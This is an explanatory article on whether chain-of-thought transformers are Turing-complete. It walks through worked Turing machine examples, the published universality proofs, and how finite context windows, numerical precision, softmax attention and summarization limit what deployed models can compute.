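# Limits on the universality of chain-of-thought reasoning: finite context, numerical precision and per-step error

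## What does it mean for a reasoning system to be universal?

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps, called its trace, before it gives an answer. Theorists have proved that a model with a trace of unlimited length can compute anything that any computer can, and they call such a system universal, or Turing-complete. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these theorems and the much tighter limits on models that answer without a trace. But the proofs concern idealized models. To see which idealizations matter, one needs to know how a language model produces text and what computer scientists mean by a universal machine.

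### From tokens to a trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. Nearly all large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs the next one. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

The pass first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, and then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately.

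An attention layer computes three vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, which gives one score for each. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights that add up to one. The position receives the weighted average of the value vectors. If three positions score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally.

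After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Deployed systems usually draw the next token at random using these probabilities. Most theoretical papers take the most probable token instead, according to *Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter of lecture notes from 2024. The same text then always produces the same next token, so the model is an ordinary function.

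To produce a trace, software appends each new token to the text and runs the whole model again on the longer sequence, as many times as needed. Every vector inside the model depends only on the tokens so far, so the text is the computation's only working memory. A step of reasoning, such as one move in a puzzle, may take one token or many.

### Two Turing machines run by hand

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s, is the standard model of computation. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol or a blank, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed, finite set of states. At each step, it uses its state and the symbol under the head to look up a rule, which specifies what to write in the cell, which way to move the head and which state comes next.

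A machine that accepts a string of bits if the string contains an even number of 1s needs only two states. It starts in the state "even", with its head on the leftmost bit.

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | move right | move right, switch to odd | accept |
| odd | move right | move right, switch to even | reject |

On the input `1011`, the state changes from even to odd at the first 1, stays odd at the 0, returns to even at the second 1 and becomes odd at the third. The head moves only right and writes nothing. When it reaches the blank after the input, the machine correctly rejects, since there are three 1s.

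Other problems require the head to move back and forth. Suppose the machine must accept exactly the strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. One method is to erase a 0 from the left end, move to the right end, erase a 1 there, move back and repeat.

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| take a 0 | erase it, move right, switch to run right | reject | accept |
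| run right | move right | move right | move left, switch to take a 1 |
| take a 1 | reject | erase it, move left, switch to run left | reject |
| run left | move left | move left | move right, switch to take a 0 |

On input `0011`, the machine changes the tape to `-011`, `-01-`, `--1-` and then `----`, where a dash is a blank, and accepts at its fifteenth step. On `0101`, it erases the outer 0 and 1, reads a 1 where there should be a 0, and rejects.

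Computer scientists measure such runs by time, the number of steps, and space, the number of tape cells the machine uses. On an input of length n, the even-ones machine takes n + 1 steps. The erasing machine takes n²/2 + 3n/2 + 1 steps on a string that it accepts. For 1,000 symbols, the even-ones machine takes 1,001 steps and the erasing machine takes 501,501, although both visit only 1,001 cells.

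### One machine that runs all the others

A rule table is finite, so anyone can write it as a string of symbols on a tape. Turing showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can take such a description of any other machine, together with an input, and simulate that machine on the input step by step. The universal machine's own table stays the same for every task, because the program arrives as part of the input.

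As the term is used for language models, a system is universal if, given the right program, it can compute every computable function on inputs of any length. The requirement to handle any length matters because, if inputs were limited to 1,000 symbols, a very large lookup table could store the answer to every one and would do as well as a universal machine. Universality therefore concerns what happens as inputs and computations grow without limit.

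Universality also requires the system to be able to run forever. A Turing machine given an input may accept, reject or never halt, and Turing proved that no machine can tell in every case whether another will halt. A faithful simulation has to reproduce all three outcomes. In *Transformers with intermediate steps*, the transformer must eventually output an "accept" token if the machine accepts and a "reject" token if it rejects, and must never output either if the machine runs forever. A model that generates a number of tokens set in advance by the input length does not meet this condition. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the full result requires a model that stops when it generates a special token.

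A transformer with fixed weights is universal if it can imitate one universal Turing machine, with the program to be run supplied in the prompt. This does not require an account of what it would mean for one transformer to simulate another. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) observe that nobody has a clean account of that, since a transformer's behaviour lies in its layers and learned weights and it has no readable table of rules.

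### A ladder of machines

Some kinds of machine are more powerful than a two-state checker but weaker than a universal machine, and they differ mainly in how much memory they have. Theorists compare them by the languages they can recognize. A language here is a set of strings, and a machine recognizes it if it accepts every string in the set and no others.

The finite automaton, the weakest of these machines, reads its input once from left to right and has no storage except its state. The even-ones machine is effectively a finite automaton. The languages that finite automata recognize are called regular, and the equal-numbers language from the second example is not one of them. Suppose an automaton with 50 states reads strings of 0s. There are more possible counts of 0s than states, so it must be in the same state after two different counts, say 12 and 40. From then on it cannot distinguish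 the two cases. If it correctly accepts twelve 0s followed by twelve 1s, it also wrongly accepts forty 0s followed by twelve 1s.

A linear-space machine is a Turing machine whose tape may grow only in proportion to the length of the input. The erasing machine qualifies, since it needs only one cell beyond the input. Such a machine can run for a very long time, but it has only finitely many configurations (combinations of state, head position and tape contents) on any given input. With four working states, five cells and three symbols per cell, there are 4 × 5 × 3⁵ = 4,860. If a machine of that size is still running after 4,860 steps, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. So if we know the limit on a machine's space, we can determine whether it halts by running it for as many steps as it has configurations.

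The unrestricted Turing machine is the most powerful of these models because it has more memory. The space hierarchy theorem, a classical result from the 1960s, establishes that machines with suitably more space can solve problems that they cannot solve with less. No program can make a linear-space machine universal.

### Why a single forward pass is shallow

Transformers are hard to place in this hierarchy. A forward pass has no head moving along a tape, and it does most of its work at all positions at once. Theorists therefore compare it with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that carries signals from inputs to output without loops. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. Depth measures how much of the work has to happen in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial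 Depth* (2026) defines the serial computation that a function requires as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it, with no limit on parallel work.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so one built for 1,000 bits cannot take 1,001. Recognizing a language therefore requires a circuit family, with a separate circuit for each input length. Suppose the Turing machines are numbered, and the circuit for length n ignores its input and outputs 1 if machine n halts on a blank tape and 0 if it does not. Each circuit just outputs a constant, but the family as a whole determines which machines halt, which no single machine can do. This is possible because the answers are built into the choice of circuits. Theorists usually exclude such families by requiring uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must generate the circuit for every length.

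The same caution applies to results about transformers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) define what transformers can solve so that a different transformer is allowed for every input length, and they note that this departs from earlier work. Such a theorem describes a series of models and does not by itself give one model that handles all lengths.

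TC0 is the circuit class that matters most here. It contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates may have any number of inputs, and besides AND, OR and NOT they include MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A single forward pass of a transformer stays within TC0 under the usual assumption that the number of bits in each value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A longer input adds positions for the model to process in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the circuit's depth stays constant.

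Some easily stated problems seem to lie outside that class. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, which most theorists believe constant-depth threshold circuits cannot do. A more surprising example, because it needs almost no memory, is finding the net effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 called the group A5. A finite automaton with 60 states solves this by updating a running result. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains why, if a constant-depth threshold circuit family of reasonable size could always solve it correctly, every problem in NC1, a class thought to be larger than TC0, would also be in TC0. Few expect that, but nobody has ruled it out. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC0 equals the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

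Le and colleagues oversimplify, for models in TC0, when they write that constant-depth transformers are less powerful than finite automata under realistic assumptions. The models' failure on rearrangements depends on the unproved conjecture. Even if the conjecture holds, neither kind of machine can do everything the other can, because a shallow circuit easily checks that the first half of a string is all 0s and the second half all 1s, which no finite automaton can do.

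A trace helps because each generated token starts a new pass. In the rearrangement problem, the model can write down the running result after every item. Each pass then only has to find the latest result and the next item and combine them with one lookup in a table of 60 × 60 entries. According to Li and colleagues, depth limits the number of serial operations a model can perform without a trace, but with T intermediate tokens that number can rise to T. They also trained small transformers to compose permutations, square repeatedly and evaluate circuits. The models succeeded with a trace once their depth passed a low threshold, but without one they needed great depth or failed altogether. A shallow model could do modular addition, which is in TC0, without a trace.

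The problems a model can solve also depend on the length of its trace. If the number of tokens grows only logarithmically with input length, the model stays within TC0. Le and colleagues prove that for any reasonable limit of at least n tokens on inputs of length n, raising that limit to a power even slightly above 1 makes new problems solvable. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n.

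### Window, precision and reliability

All of this assumes that the text can grow as long as the computation needs. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that theorists deliberately leave input length out of a transformer's parameters so that they can treat the transformer like an automaton that accepts strings of every length. Real models have a context window, the largest number of tokens they can read when producing the next one. The survey's example is 256,000 tokens. If the record of a computation grows longer than the window, the model can no longer read all of it, and that record is the computation's only memory.

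The idealized results also assume that the model has as much precision as it needs, where precision is the number of bits used to store each number inside it. Some proofs use arbitrary precision, and others let the number of bits grow slowly with the length of the input and trace. Li and colleagues note that practical models train and run with 16 or 32 bits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes one of the founding papers on universality, which states this limit: "Transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete."

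Finally, the models in the theorems are perfectly reliable. Their weights are set by hand so that the most probable token is always the right one, and no token is chosen at random. A deployed model gets its weights from training, its next token is often drawn at random, and each token it generates becomes input for all the later ones. In the rearrangement problem, a single wrong entry makes every later running result wrong, even if the model performs all the remaining steps correctly, unless a second error happens to cancel it.

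## What do the proofs of universality assume?

The usual proof that transformers are universal takes an arbitrary Turing machine and builds a transformer whose trace records the machine's run, one token per step. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gave the classic version. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) adapted it to current language models, in which a single stack of layers reads both the prompt and the trace.

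### Rebuilding a tape from a list of changes

A Turing machine overwrites its tape, but a transformer can only append tokens to its text. The trace therefore stores the changes to the tape rather than the tape itself. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, each token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. A machine has finitely many states and symbols, so a finite vocabulary covers every combination.

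The next token depends on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The latest token contains the state, but the model has to compute the symbol. It first finds the head's position by adding up all the moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. The symbol in that cell is whatever the machine last wrote there. If the machine has not yet written there, the symbol is the one from the input, or a blank if the cell lies beyond the input.

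An example is the erasing machine described earlier, which accepts strings of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Here its input is `01`, which occupies cells 0 and 1.

| Step | State | Sum of earlier moves (head's cell) | Last write to that cell | Symbol read | Token generated: new state, symbol written, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take a 0 | 0 | none | 0, from the input | run right, blank, +1 |
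| 2 | run right | 1 | none | 1, from the input | run right, 1, +1 |
| 3 | run right | 2 | none | blank | take a 1, blank, −1 |
| 4 | take a 1 | 1 | step 2 | 1 | run left, blank, −1 |
| 5 | run left | 0 | step 1 | blank | take a 0, blank, +1 |

By the sixth step, the machine's five moves add up to 1, so the head is on cell 1. The machine has written there twice, a 1 at step 2 and a blank at step 4. The later write counts, so the machine reads a blank in the state "take a 0" and accepts. If the model retrieved the older write, it would read a 1 and wrongly reject.

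### How attention finds the right cell

The construction needs the sum of the earlier moves, but attention computes an average. If an attention layer gives equal weight to the five earlier moves at step 6, it returns 1/5 instead of 1. The average for cell 1 therefore changes each time the head is on it, from 1 at step 2 to 1/3 at step 4 and 1/5 at step 6. The model has to map all three values to the same cell.

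Pérez and colleagues solve this by attaching the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i² to the token at position i. Suppose the head is now on cell c, and at some earlier step it was on cell d. If a and b are the position numbers for the two steps, the model can compute

(c − d)/(ab) + 1/(3a²b²)

as the dot product of a query and a key. It then attends to the earlier step for which this value is closest to zero. When the cells match, the first term vanishes. The second term is smaller for later steps, so the most recent visit wins.

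The network needs one layer to encode the input and three to generate the trace. The first of these three applies the machine's rule table, the second averages the moves, and the third looks up the last write. For a machine with Q states and S symbols, each vector has 2Q + 4S + 11 entries, regardless of input length. A machine with six states and three symbols therefore needs 35 entries per vector.

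Merrill and Sabharwal object that a real transformer cannot carry a number like i, which grows without limit, because it repeatedly rescales its vectors. This rescaling, called layer normalization, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and then scales the vector to a fixed length. Their construction uses it to remove the unwanted denominators, a method they call the layer-norm hash. For a head on cell x, the model forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), and rescaling cancels the factor 1/i. Cell 1 becomes (½, ½, −½, −½) whether x/i was 1/3 or 1/5. Two rescaled vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 if they stand for the same cell and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can match vectors for the same cell.

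With it, a transformer needs t tokens to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, plus one token for each output symbol. The model still differs from a standard transformer in that it can apply layer normalization to selected parts of a vector, and each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself.

### What each assumption contributes

The construction fails if the whole trace does not fit in the model's context window. If the window held only the last three tokens at step 6 of the example, their moves, −1, −1 and +1, would add up to position −1, which is not on the tape. Because the trace records every change, it grows much longer than the tape. The erasing machine takes 501,501 steps on an input of 1,000 symbols, so its trace would need a window of about 502,500 tokens, nearly twice the 256,000 in Kolaitis and Sengupta's example. A later construction by Li and Wang needs a window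 only as large as the space the machine uses.

Precision has to grow because the model must distinguish more positions as the text gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal allow each number bits in proportion to log(n + t), where n is the input length and t is the number of generated tokens. Numbering 502,500 positions takes 19 bits, and each doubling of the text adds one more bit.

Comparing cells takes more bits than numbering them. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, the dot product of the hash vectors is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³, and distinguishing that from 1 takes about 41 bits. An ordinary 32-bit number would round it to exactly 1. Rounding can break constructions of this kind on short contexts, even at 32 bits, as Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. Pérez and colleagues assume exact fractions of any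 length for their general theorem, but show that log T(n) bits are enough if the machine halts within T(n) steps.

Both proofs also replace softmax, the exponential weighting that real models use, with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score and splits it equally between ties. A simpler version of the look-up from Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, illustrates the difference. Each earlier step gets a score of 2hg − g², where h is the head's current cell and g is its cell at that step. The score is highest when g equals h and at least 1 lower otherwise. Adding a bonus of at most one half, which grows with the step number, makes the latest visit to cell h score highest.

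In the example, with a bonus of j/12 for step j, the scores at step 6 are as follows.

| Earlier step | Cell | Score | Weight under hard attention | Weight under softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0% | 29% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 100% | 35% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0% | 14% |

Softmax therefore returns a blend of all five writes. Multiplying every score by 30 would give step 4 about 150 times the weight of step 2. But the bonuses of neighbouring steps get closer together as the run gets longer. At step 1,000, the scores of two visits to a cell two steps apart differ by only 0.001, and the same factor of 30 gives the later visit 3% more weight. The factor has to grow with the length of the text, so no single set of model parameters works for every length.

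*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first universality proof for softmax attention. The proof avoids the look-up by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape, only a finite set of states and a few whole-number counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such machines are also universal. Softmax attention is good at counting because, when the scores are equal, it computes the proportion of tokens of each kind. To handle arbitrary input strings, the model also needs information about the distance between tokens. Its attention scores include a factor of log n, where n is the length of the text, so attention still sharpens as the text grows, but by a fixed rule and with the same weights.

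Simulating a Turing machine with a counter machine takes a very long trace, because the counter machine has to store a whole tape as one huge number and change it in small amounts. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the trace grows exponentially with the number of Turing machine steps, and the precision grows linearly. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the same proof as needing only logarithmic precision. The two descriptions agree if the precision is logarithmic in the trace's length, since this logarithm is proportional to the number of steps simulated.

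Brösamle and Eckstein keep softmax and round the numbers inside the model, but they let its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run it must handle. They calculate that a common 16-bit format would then be enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, so precision hardly limits the model, but longer runs require a larger one.

Finally, the proofs assume that every step is correct, and nothing in the construction checks earlier tokens. Suppose the token for step 3 recorded a move to the right instead of the left. At step 4 the moves would add up to 3, and the model would find no earlier write to cell 3, read a blank and reject `01`, which it should accept. Even if the run continued, every later head position would be off by two cells, because each position is the sum of all the moves so far.

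Random sampling complicates the idea of an error. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Nowak, Svete and colleagues argue that comparing language models with ordinary Turing machines is a category error, because a Turing machine decides whether a string belongs to a language, whereas a language model defines a probability distribution over strings. They prove that transformers with a chain-of-thought trace can represent the same distributions as probabilistic Turing machines, which make some of their choices at random.

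A model that outputs heads half the time correctly simulates a fair coin. But if a model is meant to recognize a language and accepts `01` on 99% of runs, we need a convention for what counts as acceptance, such as a probability above one half. The universality proofs discussed above don't need this convention because they always take the most probable token, so the output is the same on every run.

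### One transformer for every program

The proofs by Pérez et al. and by Merrill and Sabharwal construct a separate transformer for each Turing machine, with the machine's rule table in its weights. In practice, though, people give one language model many tasks through its prompt. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu et al., 2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given the right prompt.

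The existence of such a transformer already followed from older results, since one can apply the standard construction to a universal Turing machine. Qiu and colleagues wanted a simpler and more efficient construction. Turing machines are awkward to write into a prompt, because they can have any number of states and tapes while the model's vocabulary is finite. So they designed a small programming language for a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells contain only 0 or 1. An instruction can move one of the heads by one cell, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell contains a given bit, or halt. For example, this program moves the head on tape A to the right until it reaches a 0:

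1. Move head A right.
2. If the cell under head A contains 1, go to instruction 1.
3. Halt.

The prompt contains the program, followed by the input. The trace records the steps of the run, and the model uses attention to find the current instruction and tape contents. If a Turing machine needs t steps for a task, the transformer needs at most about t log t tokens. Its precision again grows with log(n + t).

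Qiu and colleagues also rule out several ways in which the theorem could be trivial. A finite transformer cannot have memorized infinitely many functions, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers for infinitely many inputs. Converting the input into tokens and reading the answer off the trace cannot account for the computation either, because both procedures run in time proportional to the length of the text they handle, and many functions take longer than that to compute. However, the proof assumes hard attention, exact arithmetic and access to the whole text.

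### A fixed system or a family of models?

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that theorems of this kind do not establish universality for the systems people use. They distinguish a fixed system from a scaling family. A fixed system consists of one transformer with fixed weights, window and precision, one rule for choosing the next token, and one context manager, which is the procedure that decides which tokens the model sees once the text outgrows the window. A proof of universality for fixed systems must show that, for every computable function, a single such system computes it on inputs of every length. In a scaling family, the window, the precision or the size of the model grows with the input, so a longer input may need a different model.

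Cui and colleagues sort the published proofs by what each allows to grow. Besides the works already described, they list a proof by Malach (2024) about next-token predictors and one by Giannou and colleagues (2023) about looped transformers, which repeatedly rework a text of fixed length. In this selection from their table, n is the length of the input, t the number of generated tokens and s the number of tape cells the computation needs. The last column counts the bits in a token's whole representation, not in each number.

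| Proof | Window | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues; Nowak and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | n + t | no limit |
| Merrill and Sabharwal; Qiu and colleagues | n + t | grows with log(n + t) |
| Li and colleagues | n + t | grows with log(n + t) in one setting, with a power of n in another |
| Malach | n + t | constant |
| Giannou and colleagues | n | grows with log n |
| Li and Wang | s | constant |

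The window grows in every row. Cui and colleagues compare this with a theorem that John Savage published in 1972. If a Turing machine decides a language in time T(n), then for each input length n, some circuit with at most about T(n)² gates decides the language for inputs of that length. This does not make any single circuit universal. In their view, a series of transformers with ever larger windows is no more universal than a series of circuits.

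The comparison fits some proofs better than others. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, much as Savage has a different circuit for each, and Brösamle and Eckstein need a larger model for longer runs. But Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for all lengths, as do Qiu and colleagues. This is consistent with Kolaitis and Sengupta's view that the window limits deployed models, not the transformer itself.

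Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), which Cui and colleagues credit as their main inspiration, originally claimed that a finite-state machine could simulate any transformer. Akhlaghpour withdrew this claim after learning that the architecture has no built-in maximum context window. In the revised post, from October 2024, Akhlaghpour also accepts growing precision as long as it remains finite at every step, arguing that one can always switch to longer numbers, just as one can move to a computer with more memory.

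Akhlaghpour's remaining objections in the post are to individual papers. He examines sixteen and judges that five wrongly claim universality, eight present universal models that differ from transformers in critical ways, and three make no claim of universality but are easy to misread. Some papers fall into more than one group. He concluded that nobody had yet proved the standard transformer universal without modifying it. A year later, the softmax proof by Jiang and colleagues removed one of the main modifications, hard attention.

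Even if scaling results do not establish universality for a deployed model, they do, as Cui and colleagues accept, give precise information about the resources a computation needs. Merrill and Sabharwal show that t tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a trace of t tokens on an input of length n in space of about t + log n, by storing the tokens and recomputing everything else. A model whose trace length is proportional to its input length therefore cannot do more than a linear-space machine. If the trace may grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve in polynomial time. Improving either the simulation or the space bound by much more than a factor of log t would require a major advance in complexity theory.

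A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, so needing unlimited memory does not by itself disqualify a model from being universal. No physical computer has unlimited memory, but people still call programming languages universal because the same program could run unchanged on a computer with more memory. Qiu and colleagues' transformer comes close to this standard, since its weights and program stay the same as the text grows.

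The analogy is weaker for the work done at each step. A Turing machine reads one cell and consults a table of fixed size, however long its tape is, while a transformer has to read more text and calculate with longer numbers as the run goes on. Akhlaghpour points out that software could handle the longer numbers by storing fractions as strings of digits. But deployed models use a fixed number format and a fixed context window, and the theorems apply to them only for runs that fit within both. Beyond the window, what the system can compute depends heavily on its context manager. Cui and colleagues mention the extreme case of a context manager that can execute Python programs, which makes the whole system universal whatever the transformer does.

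## What can a model compute with a fixed context window?

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million tokens can fill the window in 10^5,000,000 ways. If the model always takes the most probable token, and each new token pushes out the oldest, the contents of the window determine everything that follows. Like a linear-space machine, the model must therefore either halt or repeat earlier contents within 10^5,000,000 further tokens and then loop forever. Schuurmans (2023) states in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model that conditions on text of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton. Random sampling can break the loop, but it doesn't give the model more memory.

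The bound is correct, but no run will ever come near it. A model that had generated a billion tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^27. The argument also applies to every physical computer. A full window holds about 16.6 million bits, or 2 megabytes, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is also a finite automaton, with far more states. For both laptops and language models, it is more useful to ask how much memory a task needs and how the machine can use it.

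### A window as long as the tape

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, determine exactly how long a window a task requires. They consider transformers whose parameters are fixed in number and precision, and whose traces can be of any length. WINDOW[s(n)] is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a transformer can solve with a window proportional to s(n) on inputs of length n. SPACE[s(n)] is the class that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n). The theorem states that, whenever s(n) is at least n,

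WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

A Turing machine can imitate the transformer using at most a fixed multiple of s(n) tape cells, however long the trace becomes. It keeps the last s(n) tokens on its tape. To generate each new token, it works through the forward pass in a scratch area of similar size, writes down the token, deletes the oldest one and clears the scratch area.

The other direction uses a Post machine, which has a finite set of states and a queue instead of a tape. In Li and Wang's version, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue at each step and adds one at the back, so the queue's length never changes. The queue holds the Turing machine's tape as a ring, with the cell under the head at the front. Suppose the tape is `abcd`, the head is on `a`, and the Turing machine replaces `a` with `x`.

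| Head moves | Queue after each Post-machine step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| right | `bcdx` | 1 |
| left | `bcdx`, `cdxb`, `dxbc` | 3 |

A right move takes one step because the next cell is already second in the queue. A left move has to bring the last cell to the front, so all the others must first move to the back, which takes 999 steps on a ring of 1,000 cells. A finite rule table cannot count that far, so the machine marks cells to recognize when the needed cell has reached the front. This marking can lengthen the process by a constant factor.

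A transformer can run the Post machine with a single layer and a single attention head:

1. Each token records a symbol and the machine's current state. The tokens in the window are the queue, with the oldest at the front.
2. If the input is shorter than the window, the model first generates blank tokens until the window is full.
3. The position code gives the oldest token in the window the value 2, the newest the value 1 and all others 0. Hard attention therefore fetches the symbol at the front of the queue.
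4. The newest token supplies the state. The small network after the attention layer looks up the state and symbol in the rule table and outputs the next token.
5. The new token joins the back of the queue, and the oldest token drops out of the window.

The window has to grow with memory but not with running time. Merrill and Sabharwal's model may need to look up a write from any point in the run, but the queue model copies every symbol again on each pass around the ring, so the current contents of every cell are always among the last s(n) tokens. For the erasing machine on 1,000 symbols, a window of about 1,001 tokens is enough, compared with about 502,500 for the earlier construction.

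The window also cannot be substantially shorter than the memory a task requires. If it were, the first half of the proof would give a Turing machine that solved the task in less space than the task requires.

If the window can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that Turing machines can solve with polynomial memory. Most theorists believe that some of these problems can't be solved in polynomial time, and so are out of reach for a model whose trace has polynomial length. Li and Wang also cite Ryan Williams's 2025 proof that any problem a multi-tape Turing machine solves in t steps can be solved by another machine in space proportional to √(t log t). Ignoring constant factors, a computation of 10¹² steps would need a window of only about six million tokens, although the trace might be far longer than 10¹² tokens.

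### Paying for a short window with a longer trace

The queue saves memory but needs many more tokens. A Turing machine that runs for t steps in s cells requires a trace whose length is proportional to t × s. On 1,000 symbols, the erasing machine takes 501,501 steps, about half of them left moves, so its trace is a few hundred million tokens long.

In a second paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2026), Li and Wang reduce this overhead by using many queues of different sizes. They split the tape into two stacks, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the rest. Moving the head transfers the top symbol of one stack to the other. They spread each stack over several levels of queues, with the top few symbols in the smallest queue, which cycles quickly. When that queue fills up, half its contents move to the next level, and when it empties, the next level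 refills it.

Suppose the tape has a million cells and each stack has three levels, holding roughly 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 symbols. An ordinary operation takes about 100 tokens. A transfer involving the second level takes about 10,000 tokens but happens at most about once every 100 operations. A transfer involving the third takes about a million tokens but happens at most once every 10,000 operations. Each level therefore adds about 100 tokens per operation on average. Up to constant factors, a machine step takes a few hundred tokens instead of a million.

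Every queue needs its own attention head, which always fetches the token a fixed distance back. A tape takes six queues per level, so three levels need 18 heads. If a model has K heads across all its layers and simulates a machine with k tapes, each machine step takes a number of tokens proportional to s^(6k/K). Li and Wang put the number of heads in modern models at around 1,000 to 10,000. With 6,000 heads and two tapes, there would be 500 levels, and s^(6k/K) would be at most 2 for any memory s of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells. However, the formula treats the number of levels as a constant, and the actual number of tokens per step also rises with the number of levels.

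In both papers, the position code depends on the window length, so someone has to know in advance how much memory a task will take and set the code accordingly, although all the learned parameters stay the same. Cui, Wei and He therefore classify the result as one about a scaling family. Li and Wang list a code that adapts to unknown memory needs as an open problem, along with whether ordinary training would find such a solution.

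### How summaries limit a fixed model

Cui and colleagues compare several context managers while keeping the model and its window fixed. They allow only simple managers, to rule out any that do all the computing themselves. These managers store tokens in structures such as queues and perform fixed local operations, such as adding a token or moving the window along by one.

A common method is summarization. When the window is nearly full, the manager has the model summarize the old text, replaces that text with the summary and continues. Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a command for this. Cui and colleagues prove that, if the summary has a fixed maximum length, the whole system can recognize at most the regular languages. The system reads the input once from left to right, and its only record of what it has read is in the window. However large the window, the system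 cannot determine for strings of every length whether they are palindromes, whether their two halves match or whether they represent a correct binary addition.

Suppose a system reads a binary string of about 2 kilobytes, keeps only a 1,000-token summary of it, and must then decide whether a second string is equal to the first. It will fail on some inputs, even if the model writes the best possible summaries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible summaries, which is slightly fewer than the 2^16,610 binary strings of length 16,610. At least two different strings, x and y, must therefore have the same summary. The system then gives the same answer for x followed by x as for y followed by x, and one of those answers is wrong.

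The count applies when every difference between histories matters. In general, the summary has to hold only the information that the rest of the computation needs, which for many tasks is much less. For example, checking whether a string contains an even number of 1s requires a summary of only one bit.

Brösamle and Eckstein make this precise by letting the summary grow with the memory a task uses. The summary contains the simulated machine's tape, state and head position. Writing summaries too often makes the trace much longer, but writing them too rarely lets the text between them outgrow the window, so the model writes one after about as many steps as the tape has cells. For the erasing machine on 1,000 symbols, it writes a summary of about 1,000 tokens after every 1,000 steps. The model generates about a million tokens in total but never has to read more than about 3,000 at once.

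They also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by a standard search procedure that tries digits and backtracks. The search can be very long, but its current state always fits in a summary of limited size. A 12-layer model trained only on puzzles with traces of up to 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, each of which takes 1 million to 9 million tokens. So the model could carry out very long computations with a fixed window on a task whose memory needs stay constant.

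Six layers were nearly always enough with summaries, but the model needed to be larger without them. A six-layer model trained on unsummarized traces of up to 16,384 tokens did poorly at lengths far below that, while an eight-layer model did well.

### Universal computation with a two-token window

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) change where the new token goes. In ordinary generation, the window covers the end of the text and the new token comes directly after it. Here, the window starts at the beginning of a text that may be much longer than the window. At each step, the model reads the window, the software appends the new token to the end of the text, and the window moves forward by one token. The text ahead of the window works as a queue. Theorists have known this kind of machine, called a Lag system, since 1963.

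If the model generates one token each time, the queue stays the same length as the input, and the system has exactly the power of a linear-space machine. If the model may sometimes generate two tokens, the queue can grow and the system is universal. A two-token window is enough in both cases. A model with a two-token window and a queue can therefore check whether two strings of any length are equal, which a model with a million-token window and fixed-length summaries cannot do.

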